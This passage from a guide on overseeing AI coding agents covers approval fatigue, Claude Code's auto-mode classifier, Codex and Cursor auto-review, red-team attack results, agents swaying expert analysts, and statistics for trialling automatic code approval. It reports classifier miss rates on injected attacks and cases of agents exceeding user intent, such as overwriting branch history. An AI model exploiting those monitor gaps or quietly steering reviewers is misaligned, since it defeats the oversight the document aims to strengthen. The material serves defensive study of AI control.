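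**Limits on agents.** The shop can also cap the number of open requests per agent. If each of its four agents may have two, the reviewer never has more than eight to deal with, or about 48 minutes' work. An agent that reaches its cap has to withdraw a request, combine related ones or do work that needs no approval. Without a cap, a reviewer can most easily keep up by reading less of each request, which defeats the purpose of the review.

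Anthropic suggests tracking how long people wait at each approval point. Claude Code can log when it allowed or blocked a call, though versions from before mid-November 2026 don't log some blocked calls. An organisation should look at the slowest requests as well as the average wait, since a few six-hour waits may persuade people to look for a way around the process.

### Emergencies

Sometimes a company loses more by waiting for review than it could by releasing an unreviewed fix. It needs an emergency path for these cases, because engineers will otherwise invent one during an outage.

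By default, GitHub lets every administrator start deployments that are still waiting for approval. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes a button that starts all waiting jobs for the chosen environments and asks for a written explanation. An engineer who uses it to release one urgent fix may therefore release other deployments that were waiting for approval. A company can turn the button off, but it should then have another way to release urgent fixes, such as a short list of on-call engineers who can approve a release at any hour.

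At the shop, I would let only the on-call platform engineer and the head of the platform team use the emergency path. An agent could prepare the fix but should never be able to declare the emergency or hold the emergency account's password. Where possible, the engineer should still read the exact command to a colleague over the phone, which takes perhaps two minutes and might catch a command aimed at the wrong database. Quick automated tests should still run. The path should cover only what's needed to stop the damage, so an engineer might restore the previous version straight away and leave the permanent repair for ordinary review.

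The system should log who used the emergency path, when and why, the exact command, the version before and after, and which checks the engineer skipped. It should alert the rest of the team at once. The emergency permission should expire automatically, perhaps after an hour, so that nobody keeps it by accident.

Someone who took no part in the emergency should review the action by the end of the next working day, or within hours if it affected payments, permissions or customer data. The reviewer should check both the change and the decision to skip approval, because a hurried fix can stop an outage and still underpay customers. The shop can open this review automatically and block the engineer's next non-urgent release until the review is complete.

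The shop should also count how often engineers use the path. If they need it once or twice a year, it is probably working as intended. If they use it every week, ordinary review is too slow, and the shop needs another reviewer or fewer requests.

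## How well people approve, and when a classifier does better

A reviewer can approve a dangerous action without reading it, even when every relevant fact is on the screen. This delays the work without making anyone safer. The best figures on how often it happens come from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89% for Claude Code's classifier.

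### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, the classifier reviews these actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from 7 August 2026, cites the experiment as a reason for making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans.

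The testers did coding tasks in a special environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. According to ITmedia, a Japanese technology publisher, approving it did no damage because only the prompt's wording had changed, and the testers didn't know what the study was measuring.

*Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) gives the totals and the number of commands that only one of the two stopped. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

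| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. At their overall rate, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so those commands were probably harder for people to recognise too.

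Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes this as approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Part of the drop may instead occur because testers who click without reading reach 50 prompts sooner. Fatigue also doesn't explain why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands when they had barely started.

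In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. That figure proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a task, compared with 3% of single prompts. A plan gives people more to disagree with, and someone who rejects it may just prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure the share of faults they catch. Still, the higher rate suggests that people read a question when it seems worth reading.

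Many users get rid of the prompts. Vonk reports that 62% of users have clicked "don't ask again" or used a mode that skips permission checks, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Without a classifier, those sessions would usually get no review.

### Reasons for caution

The testers had nothing of their own at risk. A developer whose customers could lose data might read more carefully, so 13.6% may be too low for such developers.

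The commands were also chosen to be obviously dangerous, which should have helped both the testers and the classifier. Real mistakes are often harder to recognise. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

A catch rate also leaves out false alarms, so a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. The classifier wrongly blocks only 0.4% of actions in real traffic, so its high catch rate doesn't come from blocking nearly everything.

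Anthropic commissioned the experiment and sells the product that benefits from it. Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety results. The objections are good reasons to distrust the exact figures, but they probably don't reverse the result, because real users would have to be more than six times as attentive as the testers to match the classifier on these commands.

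### How the classifiers work

Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow, block or require approval for particular actions. It then lets Claude read files, search and edit inside the project folder without review, since version control makes the edits easy to inspect and undo. The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, the use of outside tools and edits outside the project folder. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* lists what the classifier blocked by default at launch in March 2026, including releases to production, mass deletions in cloud storage and force pushes.

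The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions. Anthropic withholds Claude's reasoning and replies so that Claude can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also withholds tool results, such as the text of a web page, because an attacker can hide instructions there (prompt injection). A separate check scans tool results for hidden instructions before Claude reads them.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, so it wrongly flags 8.5% of actions. The second uses reasoning to recheck only the flagged actions, which reduces false alarms to 0.4%.

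Even if a classifier blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its blocks may be mistaken. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier catches 89% of those. In 100,000 actions, it would block about 9 dangerous ones and 400 harmless ones. The mistaken blocks matter little if the agent can find another way to do the job, but they would matter a lot if every block interrupted a person.

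Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts in a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. According to Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Cursor's version also uses sandboxing and lists of permitted commands to reduce the number of actions that need review.

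| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reading, searching and edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox already allows | Many commands that the sandbox or a permitted list covers |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | A short transcript, including tool results, and the exact request | The action and its context, plus access to project files |
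| What happens on a block | Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user | Codex gets the reason and an order not to work around the refusal | The agent gets an explanation and often finds a safer way |
| When a person is called | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or when Claude asks | When Codex has no safer way, or after repeated denials stop its turn | When a block leads to a question for the user |

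The products differ most in how much the reviewer can find out. Suppose an agent tries to run `cleanup.py`, a script that a colleague wrote. Cursor's classifier can open the script and see that it deletes old orders, while Claude Code's classifier has to judge from the command and what the user asked for. But a reviewer that reads more files and tool results also sees more text that an attacker could have written.

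Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. People are therefore interrupted less, but these figures don't measure how many dangerous actions the classifier misses. To test the classifier, Cursor labelled 6,122 actions from its own developers' sessions and added invented cases of rarer dangers, such as an agent reading secrets. It also ran cases repeatedly. If the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four, its instructions were usually too vague.

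### Real sessions and deliberate attacks

Anthropic also re-examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 0 meant a local action that the user could reverse, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm such as leaking a company's entire source code. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

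This is closer to real work than the experiment, but users chose their own mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so more may have been at risk in the manual sessions. Some of the harmful commands in those sessions may also have run without a prompt. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had a rule that allowed some shell commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules. The figures therefore can't separate the effect of the classifier's judgement from the effects of differences in work and settings.

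Apollo Research, an outside organization that evaluates the safety of AI systems, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public and what rules applied to the data. The miss rate fell to 7% on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one caught. Apollo designed the attacks to expose weaknesses, so 7% isn't the miss rate for ordinary work.

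Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If each scenario is counted once, this result is compatible with up to about 4% of similar scenarios succeeding. Treating all 720 attempts as independent tests would lower that limit to about 0.4%, but repeated attempts at the same scenario are not independent.

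When the classifier missed one of the 52 real cases, it had usually recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. This suggests that people can still help by clarifying what they agreed to. The user knows what they meant, so a short question about it is a good use of their attention. A classifier is better suited to checking large numbers of routine commands for obvious danger.

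### When blocks keep coming

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it leaves the most troublesome sessions to people, who did worse than the classifier in the experiment. If the testers had received every command the classifier blocked as an ordinary prompt, and had answered as they did in the experiment, they would have stopped only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Users would probably be more careful after a series of blocks, because the situation is unusual, but relying on that would be risky.

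Codex handles this more cautiously. After three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, it stops the agent's turn. The user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewing agent then checks the action again and can still refuse it.

Help Net Security reports that Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing Claude's actions before high-risk changes, such as those to production systems or critical infrastructure. The testers in the experiment missed 86% of dangerous commands, but people reviewing high-risk changes may do better because they can have advantages the testers lacked. A request to change a production system can be rare, go to someone other than the person at the keyboard, and come with the facts needed to judge it.

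A company can make Claude Code follow this advice by writing an "ask" rule for particular actions. The rule triggers a prompt even in auto mode, while a "deny" rule blocks the action in every mode. The online shop could let the classifier review routine commands, require a prompt for any command that touches live servers, and deny any command that would delete its customer database.

### How people review AI-written code

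A code reviewer usually has longer to decide than someone answering a permission prompt, but can still run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a business software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged changes per engineer. The study team included researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and the data cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes between January 2024 and April 2026.

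The company reached its target after ten months. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

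People reviewed a smaller percentage of changes, but the number they reviewed did not fall, because there were later 310 changes for every 100 at the start.

| | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

The total number of reviews with comments rose, but the typical reviewer still wrote about three a month, while silently approving twice as many changes as before. It seems reviewers had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and approved much of the extra work without comment. Some of these approvals were probably sound, since a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to add.

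Reverts did not increase as a share of changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have made up for the missing human ones, the lost human reviews may not have been catching much, or the damage may not have appeared yet. He and colleagues read the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects and maintenance problems don't lead to reverts. They studied one company with unusually generous AI budgets, so other companies may fare differently.

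Reviewers still scrutinised AI-written changes. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get human review as the others. After the target was set, the AI-labelled changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge.

Results from public projects are less consistent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded human review, though maintainers may have read some of them without recording it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source projects for AI research, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI. The rate for AI changes was typically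 8.1 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor instead of by pull request. Among people running fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. A few very productive people may therefore account for much of the unreviewed AI code.

By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review had fallen sharply by early 2026. They also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both results could be true, because a project can assign reviewers to more of its agents' changes while each reviewer becomes less thorough.

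### Experts who adopt the agent's view

Even an attentive reviewer may not be independent. Automation bias makes people overlook problems that a machine doesn't report, or follow its advice despite evidence against it. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, quotes a Drexel University professor who says that when an AI system works reliably for months, employees get used to their checks rarely changing anything. They then have to step in and take responsibility when it fails.

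In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin published *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*. They asked experienced data analysts to decide whether a fictional advice programme for farms should expand. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts worked with Claude Code and 11 chose to work without it. Each analyst made four choices between reasonable methods, such as whether to measure a farm's productivity by its harvest per hectare or per unit of cost.

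A secret coin toss determined which option the agent argued for. The agent could not misrepresent the data and had to give way if the evidence went against its preference. Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if it had no influence. If an analyst either followed the agent or chose as though it had not spoken, the agent decided about 72% of choices, because 72% plus half of the remaining 28% is 86%.

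Given the coin toss, analysts can't have agreed so often just because the agent chose better. Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, since both options were reasonable. But counting an analyst's agreement as a second opinion would mostly have meant counting the agent's opinion twice. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, while only 15% said where the arguments came from. About half felt the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

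The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* notes that the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, so its influence in ordinary work may be weaker. The agent may also have been useful, since three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious errors in their methods, compared with six of the 11 who worked without it. But the second group had less experience on average, so the agent can't explain the whole difference.

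### Fewer and larger questions

Asking people fewer questions is the best-supported remedy, though the evidence is indirect. People reject plans far more often than single prompts, and they stopped fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew. OpenAI advises companies that get too many requests to adjust the sandbox first. They can permit a specific command, such as the one that runs the tests, but permitting every command that starts with `python` would be a mistake because a Python program can do almost anything.

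Suppose one of the shop's developers gets 60 prompts a day, including 40 for running tests and 15 for writing to a temporary folder. Two narrow rules that allow those actions automatically would leave five prompts. The developer is much more likely to read five prompts than 60.

However, someone asked to approve a whole plan at once can miss a dangerous detail, such as the seventh of ten steps replacing a database. The plan should therefore list any step that can't be undone, and the agent should ask again before taking it. Approval of the plan shouldn't count as permission for actions the plan didn't mention. Many of the classifier's misses came from treating approval that way.

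A fair test would show half of a group a dangerous action in a plan and show the other half the same action in a single prompt. The contrast between 39% and 3% can't replace that test, because people may have rejected plans for different reasons.

### A judgement recorded first

A reviewer who writes down a view before seeing the agent's can't have copied it. But the analysts' experiment suggests that the agent can still change the reviewer's final decision. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

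The organisation therefore has to use the reviewer's first answer instead of just filing it. It could require reviewers to explain any change from that answer, and send disagreements where a mistake would be expensive to a second person who hasn't read the agent's arguments. At the shop, a payments developer could write down how a £50 return with a £10 voucher should work before reading Copilot's description of its fix. If the code does something else, the developer can ask about that difference.

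Setting the standard for a decision in advance may also help. The agent's preferences had less effect on the analysts' final recommendation than on their choice of methods. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured something else. With only 50 people, that gap could be due to chance. The researchers say the effect was smaller because the recommendation depended more on the numbers and on a threshold for success. A reviewer with a fixed threshold is harder to persuade, though an agent can still influence the numbers that are compared with the threshold.

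### Planted cases

Real dangers may be too rare to keep a reviewer alert. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer handles 50 a day, a dangerous one arrives about once every four working weeks. An organisation can add test cases with known answers so that reviewers have a reason to expect one any day. Anthropic's experiment offers a safe way to do this, by changing what the prompt displays and ensuring that approving it does nothing.

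The experiment used a planted case only to measure attention, so it doesn't show that regular tests keep people careful. Such tests would at least reveal a reviewer who approves everything. It seems fair to tell reviewers that the tests exist and to treat early failures as a reason for training or a lighter workload.

The set of planted cases should include good work as well as bad, because a reviewer can catch every planted fault by refusing everything. People also disagree about what good work is. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes, mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. Some may have rejected code that no longer met their standards, but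 the result still suggests that one reviewer's refusal doesn't prove a change is bad. Several people should therefore agree on the right answer for each planted case.

### Limits on load and size

Spreading prompts among more people would help with fatigue, but even if everyone performed like a tester at the start of a session, they would stop only about 17% of dangerous commands. Limiting each person's workload is more promising for tasks that people do well when they have time, such as reviewing code they know.

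According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic estimates that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce. The company's agents spend 80% of session time waiting for a person to respond, so staff are under strong pressure to answer quickly.

He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as the capacity to write code. Suppose each of the shop's four payments developers can do three careful reviews a week, or 12 in total. Each change to the payments code needs two approvals, so the team can properly review six changes a week. If agents submit ten, the shop should hold four back or find more qualified reviewers. Otherwise the developers will probably give all 20 approvals, some of them carelessly.

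Some open-source projects already limit what reaches their reviewers. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that the terminal program Ghostty automatically closes pull requests unless a maintainer has vouched for the contributor. Projects can also cap the number of open pull requests from outsiders. These limits protect reviewers' time, but they can shut out a newcomer with a good fix.

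Smaller changes are also easier to review, but pull requests are getting larger. DX, a company that measures developers' work, reports in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* that the median pull request grew from 44 to 72 lines in the year to June 2026. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research that links the size and spread of a change to the reviewer's load and ability to find defects. This is compatible with the finding at Amazon Prime Video that size is a poor predictor of incidents, because a small change can be easy to read and still be dangerous.

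Splitting a change has a cost as well, because one reviewer still has to test all the parts together.

### Time and authority to refuse

The company that He and colleagues studied judged its progress by the number of merged changes per engineer. That number would have been higher if a reviewer approved a bad change without reading it than if the reviewer refused it. He and colleagues advise setting targets for how much code people review and how deeply, and tracking the code that people no longer review.

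Reviewers also need permission to send a change back before spending an hour on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, uses the term "reviewability debt" for the explanation, testing and ownership that a change lacks and the reviewer has to supply. Correct code can have this debt too. If Copilot submits a working fix to a refund calculation with no explanation of why the old one was wrong, the reviewer has to work that out, even though the developer who requested the fix could have explained it in a minute.

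Many projects now have rules that put more of this work back on the contributor. The survey cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use. A contributor can easily satisfy a rule requiring human involvement by putting their name on the change. A more useful rule would require them to answer the reviewer's questions, and let the reviewer refuse the change if the contributor can't.

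## Checking that the review paths work

An organisation can test whether its rules send the right changes to people by running the rules for a while without enforcing them. Once it starts enforcing them, it has to keep checking, because the agents, the code and the reviewers all change.

### A trial in which people still decide

In an observe-only trial, people review every change as before, while the router (the classifier or risk score that sorts changes) and any AI approver record what they would have done. The AI code review vendor cubic calls this shadow mode. According to cubic's *auto approval*, the mode never submits a real approval, and cubic suggests starting with low-risk repositories, such as documentation and internal tools. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic similarly advises starting Claude Ship on a single repository and setting a monthly spending limit. The limit is useful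 because, according to Help Net Security, a policy that relies on Claude's review triggers a paid review even in observe-only mode.

Suppose the online shop's website team has eight developers, who look after the product and help pages in a repository of their own. They merge 100 changes a week outside their protected files. A six-week trial might give these invented results:

| | Person approved | Person sent it back |
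|---|---|---|
| Router would have cleared it | 279 | 21 |
| Router would have sent it to a person | 240 | 60 |

The team should look most closely at the 21 changes that the router would have cleared but a person sent back. Someone who doesn't know which verdict came from the router should read each one and decide whether it contains a serious fault, a minor fault or only something the reviewer disliked. A rejection alone is weak evidence of a fault, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had already merged. If any of the 21 contains a serious fault, the team should correct the rule that would have cleared it and restart the trial for that kind of change. The 240 disagreements in the other direction took up only reviewers' time, and they suggest where the team could widen automatic approval later.

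Agreement needs checking too, because the router and the person can miss the same fault. In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer describes searching five weeks of logs for changes that Claude had reviewed and another company's model then reviewed again. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 such reviews, including a refund that the code counted twice after a payment service timed out. These numbers are rough, because one large change accounts for 12 of the 29, some of the bugs arrived after Claude's review, and about a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong. Even so, the website team would be unwise to assume that its 279 agreements were all sound changes, and somebody should read them again.

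That second reader shouldn't know what the router decided. In observe mode, according to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a check on the pull request shows what the policy would decide, and Claude adds a comment with its reasons. Reviewers who see these may go along with them, which would make the router look better than it is. The team can give its second readers a copy of the change without the check or the comment. The team should also confirm that the reviews it is measuring ran, as ryanvale advises.

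### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the website team rereads all 300 changes that the router would have cleared and finds no serious fault. If the true rate of serious faults were p, the chance of n clean changes in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). That chance drops to 5% when pn reaches about 3, so with 95% confidence

p < 3/n

| Clean changes read | Serious faults are rarer than |
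|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the readers find one serious fault, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and if they find two, it becomes 6.3. One fault in 300 changes therefore gives a bound of about 1.6%.

The rule assumes that readers notice every serious fault. If they notice only half, 300 clean readings support a bound of 2%, and if they do no better than the testers who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, the bound is about 7%. The team also has to read either all the changes or a random sample, and start again whenever it alters the router or the agents' model. If a team separately tests 20 kinds of change that each have a true fault rate of 1%, about one kind will get through 300 readings with no fault by luck.

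The team can use the cost rule to work out how many readings it needs. If a serious fault on the website costs $4,000 more when the team finds it after release, a reviewer catches half of such faults, and each review costs $20 including the delay, reviewing first pays only when more than 1% of changes have a serious fault. A clean sample of 300 is then enough. At ten minutes each, the readings take 50 hours, or about an hour a week for each developer during the trial. If the extra cost were $40,000, the team would need 3,000 clean readings.

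### Why protected code stays with people

The shop's payments code gets about ten changes a week. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 would ruin the company, the shop would need 300,000 clean changes, which would take about 580 years. Even after 3,000 clean changes, which would take nearly six years, the shop couldn't rule out a rate of one ruinous change in 1,000, or about one every two years.

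The shop has no such proof for its human reviewers either, but the case for keeping them doesn't depend on it. Two careful approvals take little effort compared with the loss they might prevent, someone who knows the payments code may notice what a model overlooks, and a named person remains answerable for the decision. An AI reviewer's good record is a reason to have it read payments changes as well, but no sample the shop could collect would justify removing the human reviewers.

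### What the usual measures hide

Once automatic approval is on, the organisation can track its effects with a few measures, but each can improve for a bad reason.

| Measure | What it hides |
|---|---|
| Revert rate | Faults nobody has noticed, and faults that someone repaired with a new change |
| Incident rate | Small losses that add up, and any trend in a team that has only two or three incidents a year |
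| Share cleared without a person | Whether those changes were safe, since a careless router clears more |
| Waiting time | How closely people read, since skimming shortens the queue |
| Refusal rate | Whether the work was good or the reviewers careless |
| Faults found in sampled cases | Whatever the second reader also missed |
| Use of the emergency path | Engineers who get around review by another route, such as administrator rights |

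Wang describes how the Claude Code team combines several of these. The team measures the human time that review takes by tracking the number of human approvals and comments per pull request and how long each pull request waits for a person. It checks any time saved against revert and incident rates. If those rates rise, people are spending the saved time on repairs.

Reverts also arrive late, because a fault may not be found until three weeks after it is merged. The most recent changes therefore nearly always look better than they are. A team can correct for this by grouping reverts by the date of the original merge and waiting a month before judging any group.

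### What a low refusal rate means

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts, and it later reported 97%. If the two figures are comparable, the share of prompts refused more than halved. Claude may have proposed fewer bad actions, users may have been reading less, or the more careful users may have changed their settings so that they saw fewer prompts. As with the insurer's reviewers, we can't tell which from the approval rate alone.

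Planted cases measure the second of these directly. Suppose two reviewers each refuse 2% of changes, always for a good reason, and the team gives each of them 20 planted faults:

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 2% | 2% |
| Planted faults caught | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Implied share of changes that are faulty | 2.2% | 8% |
| Faulty changes approved, per 1,000 reviewed | 2 | 60 |

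The third row is the refusal rate divided by the catch rate. Twenty cases give only a rough catch rate (the second reviewer's could be anywhere from 9% to 49%), but that is enough to show that the two reviewers' rates differ. The planted faults should be about as hard to spot as real ones. If they are much easier to spot, both reviewers will look more careful than they are, and the team will underestimate how many faults get through.

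The same method works on the router. The team can submit a harmless edit to a protected file, describe it as a documentation fix, and check whether the system still requires the owner's approval. This takes a few minutes and would reveal most of the common faults in branch rules before they let a real change through without that approval.

### The Claude Code team's test set

A short trial contains few serious faults, so it gives little evidence of how many a reviewer would miss. Past failures are a quicker source of such faults. @IT describes how the Claude Code team collected pull requests that had caused incidents or that it had later reverted. Engineers who knew the code confirmed each bug and where it began. The AI reviewer now runs on this set every day, and the team scores it again whenever someone changes its prompts, tools or model. According to paddo, the team drops any change that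 doesn't raise the score.

To measure false alarms, the team also sorts the reviewer's comments by whether people fixed the problem, called the comment wrong, explained that the behaviour was intentional, or decided that the code was fine. The team's first priority is catching bugs, and its second is reducing the number of review rounds.

The test set is biased because every bug in it got past the checks in use at the time, so a reviewer may score badly on it and still catch most ordinary mistakes. Vaughan cites an earlier retrospective at Anthropic, in which automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. This doesn't show that the other two-thirds needed human judgement, as Vaughan infers, because whatever human review existed at the time had missed those bugs too. Repeated tuning may also teach the reviewer to find only the bugs in the test set. A team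 can guard against this by keeping its newest incidents out of the set and using them only for an occasional final test.

After each incident, the Claude Code team asks which layer of checks should have caught the fault. At the shop, the repair depends on which layer it was. If a test should have caught a wrong refund, someone writes the test. If the router cleared a change it should have held, the file may belong on the protected list. If a person approved the change, the team should find out how many others that person had to review that day. When Claude's review misses something, the Claude Code team works out what the model lacked and adds it to the instruction files, a skill (a reusable set of instructions for Claude) or a new check.

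In October 2026 the team still lacked the "circuit breaker" its engineers want, which would tighten approvals automatically. It relied on each change's author and an engineer on weekly call to notice a general decline by watching dashboards of reverts and incidents. Meta has something close to a circuit breaker for individual runbooks, because a single incident makes a runbook ineligible for 60 days. A team that merges hundreds of changes a day needs a circuit breaker more than a slow team does, since a bad rule can let through a week's worth of faults before anyone looks at a chart.

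### Widening and narrowing automatic approval

Assembled, a software company, widened its automatic approval in steps, as described in its *Code review bottlenecks*. It began with pull requests that changed only tests. This worked, but there were only a handful of these pull requests a week. At five a week, collecting 300 clean cases would take more than a year. The company then built a system for other low-risk changes, in which OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code separately review each pull request.

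The shop's website team could set numeric triggers before it switches anything on, while nobody is under pressure to explain away a bad month. Its router clears about 50 changes a week, or 200 in four weeks. The team normally reverts 2% of such changes, so it would expect to revert about four of those 200.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| 300 sampled changes with no serious fault, a normal revert rate and no incident for 60 days | The policy's owner may add one more kind of change |
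| One serious fault in the sample | People review that kind of change until 300 more are clean |
| Eight or more reverts in four weeks | All cleared changes go back to people until the team finds the cause |
| An incident, or a protected file that merged without its owner's approval | Automatic approval stops at once |
| Sampled changes unread for two weeks | Automatic approval stops until someone has read them |

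If the team expects four reverts in a four-week period, eight or more would occur by chance in about one period in 20, so the team should get a false alarm less than once a year. If the true revert rate doubled, the trigger would have a 55% chance of firing within four weeks and about an 80% chance within eight. The team should count a repair made within two weeks of a merge as a revert. Otherwise, developers who want to keep automatic approval can avoid the trigger by fixing a faulty change instead of reverting it.

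The team found no serious fault in the trial's 300 changes, so it switches on automatic approval in week 7. Each week it reads a random 25 of the 50 cleared changes, and by the end of week 18 it has read another 300 without finding a serious fault. Of the 600 changes cleared in that time, 12 have been reverted, and there have been no incidents. The policy's owner then adds edits to internal sales reports, which brings the total to 70 cleared changes a week. This raises the expected number of reverts in four weeks to between five and six, so the owner raises the trigger from eight to ten.

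Over the next four weeks, the team reverts 11 changes. The trigger sends all changes back to human review, and a developer sorts the reverts by kind. Four came from the original 200 changes, as expected, but seven came from the 80 report edits, where the team expected one or two. The excess is very unlikely to be due to chance. The team restores automatic approval for the original kinds, keeps human review for report edits and adds the seven bad changes to its test set. Report edits can return to automatic approval after 300 clean readings, which will take at least 15 weeks at 20 a week.

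Software should narrow automatic approval without waiting for a person, because a false alarm adds only about 12 hours of review a week for this team. A named person should decide whether to widen it, and no agent should be able to edit the triggers. The team also needs enough reviewers to handle the changes that would return to human review. If automatic approval grew to 700 changes a week, a trigger would give eight developers nearly 120 hours of reading a week, and they would probably approve most of the changes unread. At that volume, the trigger should also limit how many changes the agents can submit.
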